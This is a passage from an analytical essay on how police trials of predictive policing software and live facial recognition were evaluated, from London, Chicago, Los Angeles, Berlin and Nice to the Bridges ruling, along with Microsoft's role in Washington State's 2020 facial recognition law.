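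From 2013 London's Metropolitan Police tried three commercial products, each in two boroughs, while its in-house model nominally covered the other 26. The companies supplied their software free, under agreements that forbade anyone to identify the products. The police then commissioned Bryant and his colleagues at Canterbury Christ Church University to evaluate all four systems.

Since London officers were already patrolling the flagged squares, the evaluators measured accuracy in Reading and in Slough, another town west of London. They limited each forecast to about 0.31 square kilometers, the most that a shift could realistically patrol. Hit rates ranged from 8.7 to 17.7 percent in Reading, where only the gap between the best and the worst product was statistically significant, and from 4.0 to 10.1 percent in Slough. But the evaluators could publish the results only under the letters A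 to D, so readers can't tell whether the police's own weighted sums did better or worse than the products on sale. That comparison would have been the trial's most useful result for a public body deciding whether to spend money.

Much of the success in Reading came from forecasting thefts from the person, such as pickpocketing. The products predicted between 13 and 54 percent of these thefts but at most 5 percent of burglaries. Most of the successful theft forecasts that the evaluators examined were in the main shopping area, where an officer who knew the town would probably have expected thieves anyway. Inaccurate location data also limited how precise any forecast could be. Research with another English force found that police had recorded the correct location for only 31 percent of robberies and were off by 193 meters on average, which is more than the width of the squares that two of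 the four products drew (about 150 meters).

Officers did not always use a good map. In London, foot patrols spent about 10 minutes of an eight-hour shift in a flagged square, and vehicle patrols spent about 20. In a 2015 survey of about 100 staff, 23 percent said they used the maps every shift, while 52 percent used them sporadically or never. About 56 percent thought the forecasts were inaccurate or no better than earlier methods. The respondents volunteered, so they may not have been typical. A separate analysis of three boroughs found a slight fall in crime that could have been due to chance.

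Bryant and colleagues had "considerable doubts" about the reliability of their own accuracy test, which lasted under three months and covered few crimes. They advised the police to have any product evaluated independently instead of relying on the seller's figures, and to work out whether a small gain in accuracy was worth the price.

### Scoring people, and Joh's case that these were experiments

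Other programs forecast who would be involved in crime. From 2012 to 2019 the Chicago police kept a Strategic Subject List, which gave everyone arrested in the city over a four-year period a score of up to 500 for their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The inputs included age at the latest arrest, drug arrests, and whether the person had already been a shooting victim. Officers visited people with high scores at home and handed them a letter warning of the consequences of future violence. The visits were supposed to include an offer of social services, but in 2016 only 26 people on the list attended a meeting about services, while police arrested 280.

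RAND researchers evaluated the 2013 pilot and reported in 2016 that it "does not appear to have been successful in reducing gun violence", although it may have helped police solve shootings. Commanders had received no specific guidance on what to do with the people on their lists. The police then used four more versions of the model, which nobody evaluated.

Los Angeles began a similar program, LASER, in 2011 with federal money. It used software from the data company Palantir to build profiles of suspects. Analysts gave a person five points for each factor such as gang membership, being on parole or an earlier arrest with a handgun, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. Officers realized that they could raise a person's score by stopping him again. Some of the supposed evidence that a person was dangerous was therefore a record of his earlier contact with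 the police.

Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that programs like these are experiments on human subjects, because police use an unproven tool on people to find out whether it works. She finds the experiments badly designed because the police stated no clear hypothesis, did not follow a fixed procedure, and never decided what would count as failure.

She then applies the principles that have governed American medical and behavioral research since the Belmont Report of 1979: respect for persons, beneficence (doing as much good and as little harm as possible) and justice. Justice partly concerns who bears the risks. The Chicago and Los Angeles programs mostly affected Black and Hispanic neighborhoods, where relations with the police were already bad.

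Before any such experiment starts, Joh wants a review to consider whether live testing is justified at all and whether the tool could be tested another way. The police should then state a hypothesis and a procedure, collect data accordingly, and evaluate the results and any side effects. They should not be allowed to continue an experiment that has failed.

Without a stated hypothesis, police can find some success in almost any result. Her example is ShotSpotter, a commercial system of microphones that alerts police to possible gunshots. Chicago bought it in 2018 under a $33 million contract. If officers answer an alert, find no sign of a shooting and arrest someone for drug possession, the arrest doesn't show whether the system reduces gun violence. The city's inspector general looked at 50,176 alerts and found that 9.1 percent led to evidence of a gun offense. Chicago kept the system until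 September 2024.

Police could object that much of their ordinary work is also unproven and that nobody demands an ethics review before they change a patrol route. Joh would presumably reply that these tools extend surveillance much further, and that departments buy them because of a specific promise, which they can test. Enforcement is a harder problem, because she insists that failed experiments must end but does not say who would have the authority to end them. She notes that many cities have no inspector general and that existing ones do not review every program.

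The PredPol trial in Los Angeles, which Joh does not analyze, met several of her conditions. It had a hypothesis, a control group, fixed procedures and published results. But its good design did not stop the company from overselling it or oblige anyone to act on the results.

### What ended each program

Chicago police kept using the list for three years after RAND's unfavorable evaluation. They stopped in 2019, shortly before the city's inspector general published a report saying that the scores were unreliable and that the program may in effect have punished people for crimes they had not been convicted of.

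Official scrutiny probably did end LASER. In 2019 the Los Angeles police department's inspector general reported that officers had applied the program inconsistently, that its goals had changed over time, and that after eight years the data were still too poor to tell whether it had reduced crime. The department dropped the program that April.

PredPol's most prominent customers left for other reasons. Kent Police dropped the software in 2018, after about five years, because it had struggled to show that the forecasts reduced crime. The Los Angeles police dropped it in April 2020, and their chief, Michel Moore, cited the pandemic's effect on his budget. Activists had campaigned against the software for years, so money may not have been the only reason.

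In June 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing by law. *Time* magazine had named the city's program one of the best inventions of 2011. The police chief had already suspended the software in 2017, so the ban mainly prevented its return.

Most of what the public knows about the software's wider use comes from a security lapse. Reporters followed a link on the Los Angeles police website to an unprotected online store of PredPol forecasts for dozens of departments. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analyzed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 agencies over nearly three years, and found that the software had disproportionately directed patrols to poorer neighborhoods and those with more Black and Latino residents. People in these neighborhoods therefore bore more of the burden of any mistakes, though the pattern alone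 does not prove that the forecasts were wrong, since reported crime also varies between neighborhoods. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, disputed the analysis.

In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported, a success rate below half a percent. An officer could therefore learn little from an individual forecast, and a buyer who read "proven accuracy" would have expected far better. The figure does not show that the algorithm was no better than chance, because the success rate, the share of forecasts that came true, is a different measure from the hit rate. In Reading, the best hit rate, 17.7 percent, also went with a success rate of between 0.4 and 1 percent.

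Geolitica was preparing to close by the time that analysis came out. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, took over parts of the business in 2023. SoundThinking already sold its own patrol-forecasting software, so this type of product stayed on the market after its best-known vendor closed.

None of these programs appears to have had a published rule for when to stop. They ended when a chief needed to save money, an inspector examined the records, or a new chief or city council disliked the idea. Journalists' analysis made the company's claims harder to defend, but two of its main customers had left before the analysis came out.

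### New laws and new plans

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime from objective, verifiable facts. It also doesn't cover forecasts about places, so European police may still use maps like PredPol's. Whether the ban would cover a list like Chicago's depends on what "solely" means when an officer reviews the score, or when the inputs include past arrests.

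Britain has no comparable ban, and its government has been expanding the use of AI in policing. In August 2025 it announced plans for an interactive map of England and Wales that would use AI to predict where crimes such as knife attacks and theft will happen. The first £4 million was for prototypes, and ministers wanted the map in operation by 2030. According to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, announced in January 2026 that it would invest £115 million in PoliceAI, a program to speed up the adoption of AI by all 43 police forces in England and Wales. The money also covers administrative tools and live facial recognition, so not all of it is for crime prediction.

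Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization, said in September 2026 that London's Metropolitan Police was using crime-predicting technologies, eleven years after the evaluators had told the force to test the sellers' claims for itself. The civil liberties group Liberty wants to make such testing a legal duty. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent testing before police use any AI system on the public, continuous monitoring afterward, a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory, and a regulator to enforce these rules. The plan would still produce evidence about new tools, but each tool would have to pass an independent test before police could use it on the public.

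Forecasting in the United States has moved on to other kinds of data. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page carried a report from the news site 404 Media about secretive Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity. The units pass tips to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime. Unlike PredPol, which published a trial of its method, these units became known only through reporters.

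## Live facial recognition trials in Europe, 2016–2020

Police in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice used live facial recognition in public places between 2016 and 2020 and described these deployments as trials. London and South Wales ran operational trials, while Berlin and Nice relied mostly on volunteers. The two British forces let university researchers observe, and a man in Cardiff who said the cameras had scanned him took the police to court.

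| | London | South Wales | Berlin | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Ten operational trials, 2016–2019 | 69 operational trials, 2017–2020 | August 2017 to July 2018 | Three days in February 2019 |
| Supplier | NEC | NEC | Dell, Elbex and L-1 Identity Solutions | Confidentia, free of charge |
| People sought | People on police watchlists | People on police watchlists | About 300 paid volunteers | Eight volunteers |
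| Purpose | Accuracy and usefulness to police | "Overall utility"; effect on crime prevention | Accuracy with a station's existing cameras | Accuracy in staged security scenarios |
| Who judged it | University of Essex researchers; the National Physical Laboratory | Cardiff University researchers; the Court of Appeal | The federal police | The city |
| Outcome | Permanent use, announced January 2020 | Court ruled the use unlawful, August 2020 | Ministry decided not to install it for the time being, January 2020 | City declared success and planned longer trials |

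### From camera to arrest

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal described how the force's system worked. Before each deployment, the police compiled a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, mainly from photographs taken in custody. The software turned each face into a set of measurements called a template. Cameras on a van or pole then filmed everyone who came within range, and the software picked out the faces, made a template of each one, and compared it with the templates on the watchlist.

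Each comparison gives a similarity score. If the score passes a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the two pictures. If they appear to the officer to show the same person, the officer can tell nearby colleagues, who may speak to the person and, if they have legal grounds, search or arrest them. If there is no match, the software deletes the template at once. The system could scan 50 faces a second, and may have scanned about 500,000 faces across 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018.

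The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but most systems let the police change it. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the wanted people who walk past but also flags more people who look like them. The police see the false alerts but not the misses, because a wanted person whom the system fails to recognize walks past without triggering an alert.

An alert is only an estimate that two faces match. Yeung and Li, the legal scholars who compared the four trials, argue that an alert alone does not give a British officer the reasonable suspicion needed to detain someone. On their reading, someone an officer approaches because of an alert can decline to answer questions.

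### Why two reports on London disagreed

London's Metropolitan Police held its trials at places including the Notting Hill Carnival, a Remembrance Sunday parade and a shopping center in Stratford. The watchlists ranged from 42 people to 2,401. Across the ten operational trials, officers approached people 27 times after an alert, confirmed ten matches and made nine arrests, according to figures that Yeung and Li take from a 2020 report by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Most of the arrests came in the last few trials, after the police enlarged the watchlist.

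Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, covered only the last six trials, which they watched from the control rooms. In this review, which Gikay discusses, they found that eight of 42 matches (19 percent) were verifiably correct and that 14 of 22 stops were mistaken. The software produced four more matches, which they considered unsuitable for analysis. Officers also tried to stop four other people, who disappeared into the crowd.

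In the trade press article *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, Thompson (2019) cited the finding to describe the system as 81 percent inaccurate. This slightly overstates the inaccuracy, because the 34 unconfirmed matches include the four people who got away and 16 whom officers ruled out from the pictures alone. If all four who got away had been correctly matched, 12 of the 42 matches, or 29 percent, would have been correct.

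The police attacked the findings and preferred to count errors as a share of all the faces scanned, about 0.1 percent. A third figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation, which led to widely publicized claims that the technology was "70% effective". Fussey and Murray explain in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* that this figure came from a test in which the police put volunteers' faces on a separate "blue list" and sent the volunteers past the cameras to see how many the system would recognize.

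All three figures can be true of the same system. Suppose 30,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software recognizes 70 percent of the ten, which is seven people, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, which is about 30. Officers therefore receive about 37 alerts, of which seven, or 19 percent, are correct. Anyone deciding whether officers should stop people because of an alert needs the 19 percent figure.

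The share of correct alerts also depends on where the police put the camera. If 100 of the 30,000 passers-by had been on the watchlist, the same software would have found 70 of them and wrongly flagged about 30 others, so 70 percent of its alerts would have been correct. A poor result may therefore come from a badly chosen location or watchlist as well as from weak software.

The two reports also assessed different things. The National Physical Laboratory focused on the system's performance and concluded that it would help the police "stop dangerous people and make London safer". It said the resources used for the arrests compared favorably with those used in conventional manhunts. Yeung and Li object that this comparison left out the cost of the cameras and computers, and that a manhunt targets one very dangerous suspect, whereas the watchlists included people wanted for many different reasons.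 The trials also had far more officers standing by to make stops than a normal shift would.

Fussey and Murray asked whether the trials were lawful and could show that the technology was useful to the police. They found a plan for measuring technical performance but no clear plan for measuring usefulness, and thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. They called for all live trials to stop until the police had dealt with these concerns, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. The police had seen a draft and declined to use their right of reply.

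Neither report established whether the system treated ethnic groups differently. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference, but Fussey and Murray point out that officers had engaged only about 28 people in all ten trials, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. The police also guessed the ethnicity of the people the system flagged.

### Berlin and Nice

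The Berlin trial took place at Südkreuz railway station, where the German federal police rented three facial recognition systems and connected them to the station's existing cameras. The government described the arrangements in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten* (2017), a set of written answers to opposition members of parliament. The trial began with 275 volunteers who used the station regularly. They received 25-euro gift cards, and those who passed the cameras most often could win Apple Watches.

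Each volunteer carried a transmitter that recorded when they entered the test area, so the police could check every pass against the software's output and count the people it missed. Police in the British trials could not do this for the people on their watchlists. But volunteers have no reason to hide from a camera. The German association of computer professionals FIfF (2017) recalled that an earlier police test in Mainz had failed partly because people did not look toward the cameras, and someone avoiding arrest is likely to cooperate even less.

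The government set no pass mark. When the opposition asked what recognition rate would count as success, the government replied that success depended on whether the systems offered the federal police significant added value, not on particular rates. Asked how it would tell success from failure, it said the question did not arise because the test would yield valuable findings in any case. The trial therefore had a fixed end date, but no result would have obliged the government to give up on the technology.

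In late 2017, interior minister Thomas de Maizière extended the trial by six months and announced plans to introduce the technology widely. The detailed results were still unpublished when FIfF (2018) reported this. The ministry later claimed 80 percent accuracy, but research cited by Yeung and Li puts the success rates between 12 and 65.8 percent. Campaigners against the project argued in Endstation's *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018) that the test had been illegal and that its organizers had never been open to a negative result.

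Although the federal police had judged the technology promising, the ministry decided in January 2020 not to install facial recognition in stations and airports for the time being, and to buy more ordinary cameras instead. The decision was easy to carry out because the police had only rented the software and had not built any routine operations around it. Collingridge's work supports small, reversible trials of this kind.

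Nice tested its system at one entrance to the city's carnival, with six cameras at four security gates. Confidentia, a security company based in Monaco, supplied AnyVision software for free so that its algorithms could be tested. Eight volunteers submitted photographs for the watchlist, one of which was 40 years old, and another volunteer wore a disguise. Other visitors could choose whether to enter through the test area. Organizers staged scenarios such as finding a lost child or a wanted person.

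The city called the trial a success and announced plans for tests lasting six months to a year. Eight faces are too few to support much of a conclusion. A system that fails to recognize 30 percent of people would still recognize all eight about 6 percent of the time. Repeated passes by the same volunteers would show only how well it recognized those eight people.

### Yeung and Li's test applied

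In 2025 Yeung and Li proposed that real-world trials of AI should have to produce sound evidence and be ethical and lawful. Sound evidence requires a stated purpose, a setting and method that suit it, and criteria for success chosen in advance. An ethical trial has safeguards against harm and, normally, the informed consent of the people involved. A lawful trial has a legal basis and an assessment of its effects on people's rights before it begins.

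The Berlin trial came closest to meeting the first requirement, since testing software in one busy station is a good way to find out how it will perform in others. But the trial had no pass mark, so the ministry could present almost any result as encouraging. The Nice trial was too small, and the city could learn little about open streets from a test at a controlled entrance. Neither trial was designed to show whether the technology helps officers catch anyone.

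London and South Wales did try to answer that question, but their trials were badly suited to it. London kept changing the size and makeup of its watchlists, which made the trials hard to compare. In Stratford, senior local officers blamed much of the crime on homeless people, who rarely entered the shopping center where the police put the cameras. South Wales Police said they aimed partly to test the technology's effect on crime prevention, but the Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the trials could not quantify what effect, if any, it had. Yeung and Li add that the researchers' report gives no specific purpose for the trials, only a vague aim of testing "overall utility". Neither force chose at random which days to use the technology, although the Los Angeles police had done this with two kinds of crime map.

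Yeung and Li conclude that none of the four trials produced clear evidence that live facial recognition made police better at finding suspects. The trials may have missed a real benefit, but anyone basing a law or a purchase on that benefit still had to assume it existed.

Consent was simplest in trials that used volunteers, but the Berlin trial still had problems. Passengers who had not signed up passed through the test area, with only signs and floor markings to direct them around it. The volunteers' transmitters also recorded data the police had not told them about, including their speed and the temperature.

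In London's first few trials, passers-by could not avoid the cameras. The police gave them a way to do so after the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, and civil society groups insisted. In a statement carried in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report* (2019), the Metropolitan Police said it had used the technology openly, with posters, leaflets and officers on hand to explain it. But it put no information about the trials on its website until July 2018, after five had taken place, and it did not consult local people about whether or how to hold them.

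Some of the stops were distressing. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform and led him into a side street before discovering that the match was wrong. In Romford, police fined a man for disorderly behavior after he covered his face to avoid the cameras.

The Romford case shows a difficulty with combining research and policing. Fussey and Murray point out that a person who avoids the camera is declining to take part in the research, whereas a police officer may see the same behavior as suspicious. Officers at Stratford had instructions that turning away was not suspicious in itself, but some officers in the London trials treated it as a reason to step in or as a sign that the technology was disrupting crime.

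Yeung and Li would allow operational trials after a careful legal evaluation and with safeguards in place, rather than impose a strict consent rule that would make such trials impossible. Much therefore depends on their third requirement.

### What the court decided in Bridges

Germany, France and Britain had no specific law on live facial recognition. The German government relied on the federal police's existing power to film in stations and on volunteers' consent to face matching. In France, the lack of a clear legal basis kept the authorities from running large live trials, so Nice relied on consent. British police treated their general common law powers to prevent crime as sufficient for scanning anyone who walked by.

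Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the British approach with support from Liberty. He said that South Wales Police had scanned him twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street in December 2017 and once outside a defense exhibition in March 2018. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in August 2020. A barrister called this a narrow victory in Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020).

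The judges first held that the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. They found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One category on the watchlists was people "where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. The force had written that it used the technology at every type of event because it was testing it, but the judges considered the range of places very broad and "without apparent limits".

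Because of this ruling, the force's data protection assessment also failed, since it had wrongly assumed that the privacy problem was under control. The remaining successful ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect different groups. The High Court had accepted that, for a trial, it was enough to review the evidence as the project went along. The Court of Appeal held that the duty is the same for trials, and added that it may be "all the more important" to gather the relevant information before or during a trial.

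South Wales Police offered its own figures as evidence that the system was unbiased. Over about a year, the software produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. An officer noted that 98.5 percent of the false alerts involved people he classed as "white north European". The judges replied that this proved little without knowing the racial makeup of the crowd. Everyone else would be about three times as likely as a white person to trigger a false alert if the crowd was 99.5 percent white, but less than a third as likely if it was 95 percent white. The police could not determine which figure was closer, because deleting unmatched faces, an important privacy safeguard, also deleted the information they needed.

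In the same figures, about a third of the alerts for men were correct, but only 18 percent of those for women. Many of the false alerts for women came from two people on the watchlist whose generic faces matched many others. That could explain some of the gap, but it also shows that a single watchlist entry can do a lot of harm.

The Court of Appeal rejected Bridges's proportionality challenge, upholding the High Court's finding that the two deployments struck a fair balance because any intrusion on him was brief and nobody was wrongly arrested. It also rejected his complaint about a separate data protection document. Both sides agreed that a declaration was the only remedy required, so the court did not order the police to stop using the technology.

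The judges did not say whether the missing rules should appear in a national code or in each force's own policies, but they accepted that published local policies could in principle be enough. British forces could therefore try to comply by rewriting their policies without waiting for Parliament, as later disputes showed. The court also did not decide whether the police could lawfully use photographs of people who had never been charged or convicted, because Bridges was not on a watchlist. Two years later, lawyers still disagreed about whether the judgment had accepted police use of live facial recognition in general.

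### What the suppliers said

The fullest statement from a supplier came from Paul Roberts, who ran facial recognition products for NEC's British business, in his evidence in the Bridges case. He said NEC took great care to train its algorithm on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities. But he also said that the exact makeup and sources of the training data were commercially sensitive and that NEC could not release them.

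Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias from that description. The judges did not decide who was right. They found NEC's secrecy understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police, who had neither checked the software for bias nor had anyone independent do so. A public body therefore remains responsible for finding out whether a product it buys discriminates, even if it cannot inspect the product.

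Roberts was defending a product, not arguing that trials should come before regulation, and there is no record of NEC making that argument in connection with the London or South Wales trials. The Berlin suppliers' contracts limited them to delivering, setting up and maintaining their systems. Confidentia provided its software for free, which gave it a chance to show what the product could do, but this isn't evidence of what the company thought about the law.

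Public officials made the case for testing. Fussey and Murray report that Britain's surveillance camera commissioner and biometrics commissioner had both stressed the importance of trying out new technologies. Christian Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, came closest to arguing for trials first and regulation later. He declared his city's trial, which involved eight volunteers, a success, then called for legislation that would support further use and balance security with individual rights.

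Better evidence on NEC's software came later. In August 2021, a year after the Bridges ruling, the Metropolitan Police won government funding to test accuracy and differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) carried out the tests, and NEC's New Zealand business has posted the report on its website. With a suitable threshold and a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The police would have found an independent measurement like this more useful before they began stopping people.

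### The case for having held the trials

Supporters of testing can point out that much of this criticism exists because the trials took place in the open. The Metropolitan Police let Fussey and Murray into its control rooms, briefings and planning meetings, and they thanked the force for its openness. They saw how readily officers acted on wrong matches, which no laboratory test of the software would have shown.

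The trials also gave the courts something specific to rule on. The Court of Appeal recorded that all sides had cooperated to obtain early guidance while the technology was "still in its trial phase". In *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, Tomlinson (2020) described the case as the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) called the ruling a useful step toward a clear legal framework. A moratorium from 2016 would have spared passers-by the mistaken stops, but would also have delayed this evidence and probably the ruling.

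This defense is strongest for questions that only real operations can answer, such as how officers respond to an alert. It doesn't explain why the police needed to stop strangers to measure the software's accuracy, which Berlin measured with volunteers. It also doesn't explain why operational trials had to come before rules on watchlists and locations, since the court's objections on those points didn't depend on anything found in the trials.

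The scrutiny also depended heavily on Bridges and Liberty. More than three years passed between the first South Wales deployment and the judgment, and Fussey and Murray found no British regulator with clear authority to limit the trials in the meantime. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner could give advice but not enforce it, and the Biometrics Commissioner's powers covered only fingerprints and DNA. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversaw covert operations, but the trials were overt. The Information Commissioner could enforce data protection law, but Fussey and Murray considered that law too narrow to cover all the rights at stake.

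Yeung and Li suspect that the Metropolitan Police used the word "trials" mainly to calm public fears and get people used to the cameras. This is an inference about motive, and the force's decision to admit independent observers counts against it. But the timing supports it, because the police announced permanent use in January 2020, a month before the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation came out and more than six months before the Court of Appeal ruled.

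## Facial recognition companies ask for laws, 2018–2021

While British police were trying out live facial recognition under policies they had written themselves, Microsoft, one of the largest American sellers, was asking for legislation. It first did so in July 2018, and in March 2020 its home state, Washington, passed a law that the company had lobbied for. Microsoft wanted a limited law soon, rather than trials first and regulation later, but it opposed making governments stop using the technology until someone had shown that it was accurate.

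### What Microsoft asked for

The first call for laws came while Microsoft had a public relations problem. In June 2018 critics noticed an old Microsoft marketing post suggesting that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement might use the company's facial recognition. The agency's separation of migrant children from their families was then in the news, and some people wanted Microsoft to drop the agency as a customer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in *Facial recognition technology* (2018) that the contract covered email, calendars and document management, not facial recognition. He then argued that one company's restraint would achieve little, because governments could buy from its competitors.

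Smith asked Congress to set up a bipartisan expert commission. He suggested questions for it to consider, such as whether police systems should have to reach a minimum accuracy and whether shops should need consent before adding people's faces to a database, but he did not propose rules. A commission would have taken time to report, but Microsoft said it was already selling the technology more cautiously and had turned down some customers because of risks to human rights.

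By December Smith had specific proposals, which he presented at the Brookings Institution, a think tank that Microsoft helps to fund. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Facial Recognition: Coming to a Street Corner Near You* (2018), he warned that if governments waited until some future year to act, it would be "far more difficult to bottle everything back up". This is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. Smith also thought that governments would learn faster by passing limited laws than by only observing.

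He wanted the law to make vendors explain what their systems can and cannot do, and let outsiders test them for accuracy and bias through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software use a service. Trained staff would have to review the results before anyone made a decision affecting a person's rights. Shops would have to post notices, and walking in after seeing one could count as consent. Police could use the technology to track a particular person in public only with a court order or when someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

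Smith was open about Microsoft's commercial reason for wanting a law. The company had refused some deals and did not want to lose the market to less scrupulous competitors, and a legal minimum would bind everyone. It might also have helped Microsoft by raising rivals' costs. Smith told the audience that 45 companies had submitted algorithms to the latest federal accuracy test and that Microsoft's had ranked at or near the top, so it had little to fear from published comparisons. When Washington's legislature later considered a testing rule like the one he proposed, opponents complained that it put small developers at a disadvantage, because most of them made products for government use and not for the public. Independent tests would also benefit buyers, though, whatever Microsoft's reasons for suggesting them.

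The technology news site GeekWire reported that Smith told a Seattle audience in early 2019 that if one important jurisdiction made vendors open their software to testing, it would be available for testing everywhere. ETCentric's *Microsoft Advocates For Washington State AI Regulation Bill* reported that Amazon, Washington State's other large vendor, supported "standardized testing" but had not commented on the state proposal.

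### The halt that Microsoft opposed

In January 2019 three Washington state senators introduced a bill to place a moratorium on all use of facial recognition by state and local government. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5528* (2019) would end the moratorium only after three steps. First, independent auditors would have to test the five most widely used systems under operational conditions, and the attorney general would have to certify that their accuracy did not vary significantly by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. Second, a task force of 15 people from communities with a history of being watched, such as religious minorities and protest groups, would have to report on the likely effects on civil rights. Finally, the legislature would have to pass a law with suitable restrictions.

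Microsoft opposed the moratorium and backed a broad privacy bill that included many of Smith's proposals. Biometric Update's *Duelling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate* reports that the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini asked Smith about a moratorium on police use at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, and he declined to support one. A Microsoft attorney then told state legislators that the proposed moratorium would block positive uses by government. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019), on the House version of the moratorium bill, lists two such uses raised at the hearing, reuniting missing children with their families and making passport control more efficient.

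The bill covered much more than police cameras. Washington's Department of Licensing had used face matching since 2012 to catch people applying for licenses under false names. It told legislators that without an exemption it could no longer issue one type of driver's license. Legislators could have solved that problem with an exemption, as they did in 2020.

The accuracy condition was harder to defend. Statistical significance depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the difference. If auditors tested 200 men and 200 women, a system with error rates of 1 percent for men and 2 percent for women would probably pass. If they tested a million of each, a system with error rates of 1 percent and 1.1 percent would fail. All five systems also had to pass, so one bad product could have kept four good ones out of use. Opponents had some reason to fear that the moratorium would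 never end.

In February 2019, the first House committee to consider the bill replaced the halt with a duty to follow the state's existing rules on biometric data until the tests and reports were complete. Another committee cut the bill down further, and it died in committee, as LegiScan's *WA HB1654* (2019) records. The privacy bill that Microsoft supported passed the Senate but also died in the House that year.

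### Whether a halt would reduce testing

Others in the industry also argued against moratoria. The chief executive of SenseTime, a Chinese vendor, did so in May 2019. In September, 39 groups wrote to Congress recommending alternatives to a ban, such as performance standards, more testing and better training for police. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in October that a moratorium would reduce testing of the technology.

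The Chamber's claim is doubtful for tests of accuracy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs the test that Smith boasted about. Vendors send in their algorithms, and NIST tries them on photographs the government already holds, so no police officer has to use the software. In December 2019, two months after the Chamber's claim, NIST published a study of 189 algorithms using about 18 million photographs. When the algorithms checked whether two pictures showed the same person, many of them made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A halt to police use would not have prevented this study, which provided some of the best evidence yet on bias.

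The Chamber's argument about field tests was stronger. Smith himself had warned that software that works well in a laboratory may work less well elsewhere, and NIST's tests on photographs cannot measure how an officer reacts to an alert. A moratorium that shut vendors out of a large market for years could also weaken their incentive to improve their products.

The Washington bill might have had the opposite effect, because vendors could not have sold to the state's agencies until independent auditors had tested the leading systems. But the bill would have barred those agencies from even obtaining the software, so the auditors would have needed volunteers, as in Berlin, or help from police in another state.

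### A sponsor who worked for Microsoft

In January 2020 Washington state senator Joe Nguyen introduced a new bill to let government agencies use facial recognition under certain conditions. GeekWire described him as the bill's architect and reported that he was a program manager at Microsoft. The state's legislature sits part-time, and some members keep full-time jobs. Microsoft disclosed his job when it welcomed the law in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*.

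Nguyen had a conflict of interest, since he was writing rules for a product that his employer sold. But he had not always sided with Microsoft, which opposed the moratorium that he and two other senators had proposed a year earlier. The bill's text is better evidence of the company's influence than his job is, because it includes the API for outside testers, the human review and the court order for following people that Smith had proposed at Brookings. Microsoft's *The new Washington Privacy Act raises the bar for privacy* (2020) called the bill "an important proposal", and the company's lobbyist Irene Plenefisch testified for it alongside Nguyen.

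Representative Debra Entenman offered the Washington State Legislature an alternative, *House Bill 2856* (2020), which would have barred state and local agencies from obtaining or using facial recognition for three years.

### What the two texts required

Nguyen's bill, *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (Washington State Legislature, 2020), became law on March 31, 2020, and took effect in July 2021. The table compares it with the 2019 moratorium bill as introduced.

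| | 2019 moratorium bill (not passed) | 2020 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Audit of five systems, task force report and a new state law | Public notice, "accountability report", public comment and at least three community meetings |
| Who checks | Independent auditors, the attorney general, the task force and the legislature | The agency writes the report and sends it to a local council or similar body, or to a state technology board |
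| Standard of accuracy | No statistically significant differences between groups | None, but the agency must say how it will deal with error rates above 1 percent |
| If tests find unfair differences | The halt continues for all systems | The vendor must produce and carry out a plan to reduce them within 90 days |
| Monitoring public spaces | Only with a warrant | Only with a warrant, in an emergency, or with a court order to find a missing person or identify a dead one |
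| If an agency breaks the rules | Courts exclude the evidence, and people can sue for at least $1,000 | No penalty and no right to sue |

Under the 2020 law, police normally need a warrant for live surveillance, and a judge can refuse it. This requirement was stricter than the rules British police then followed, which let each force decide where to put its cameras.

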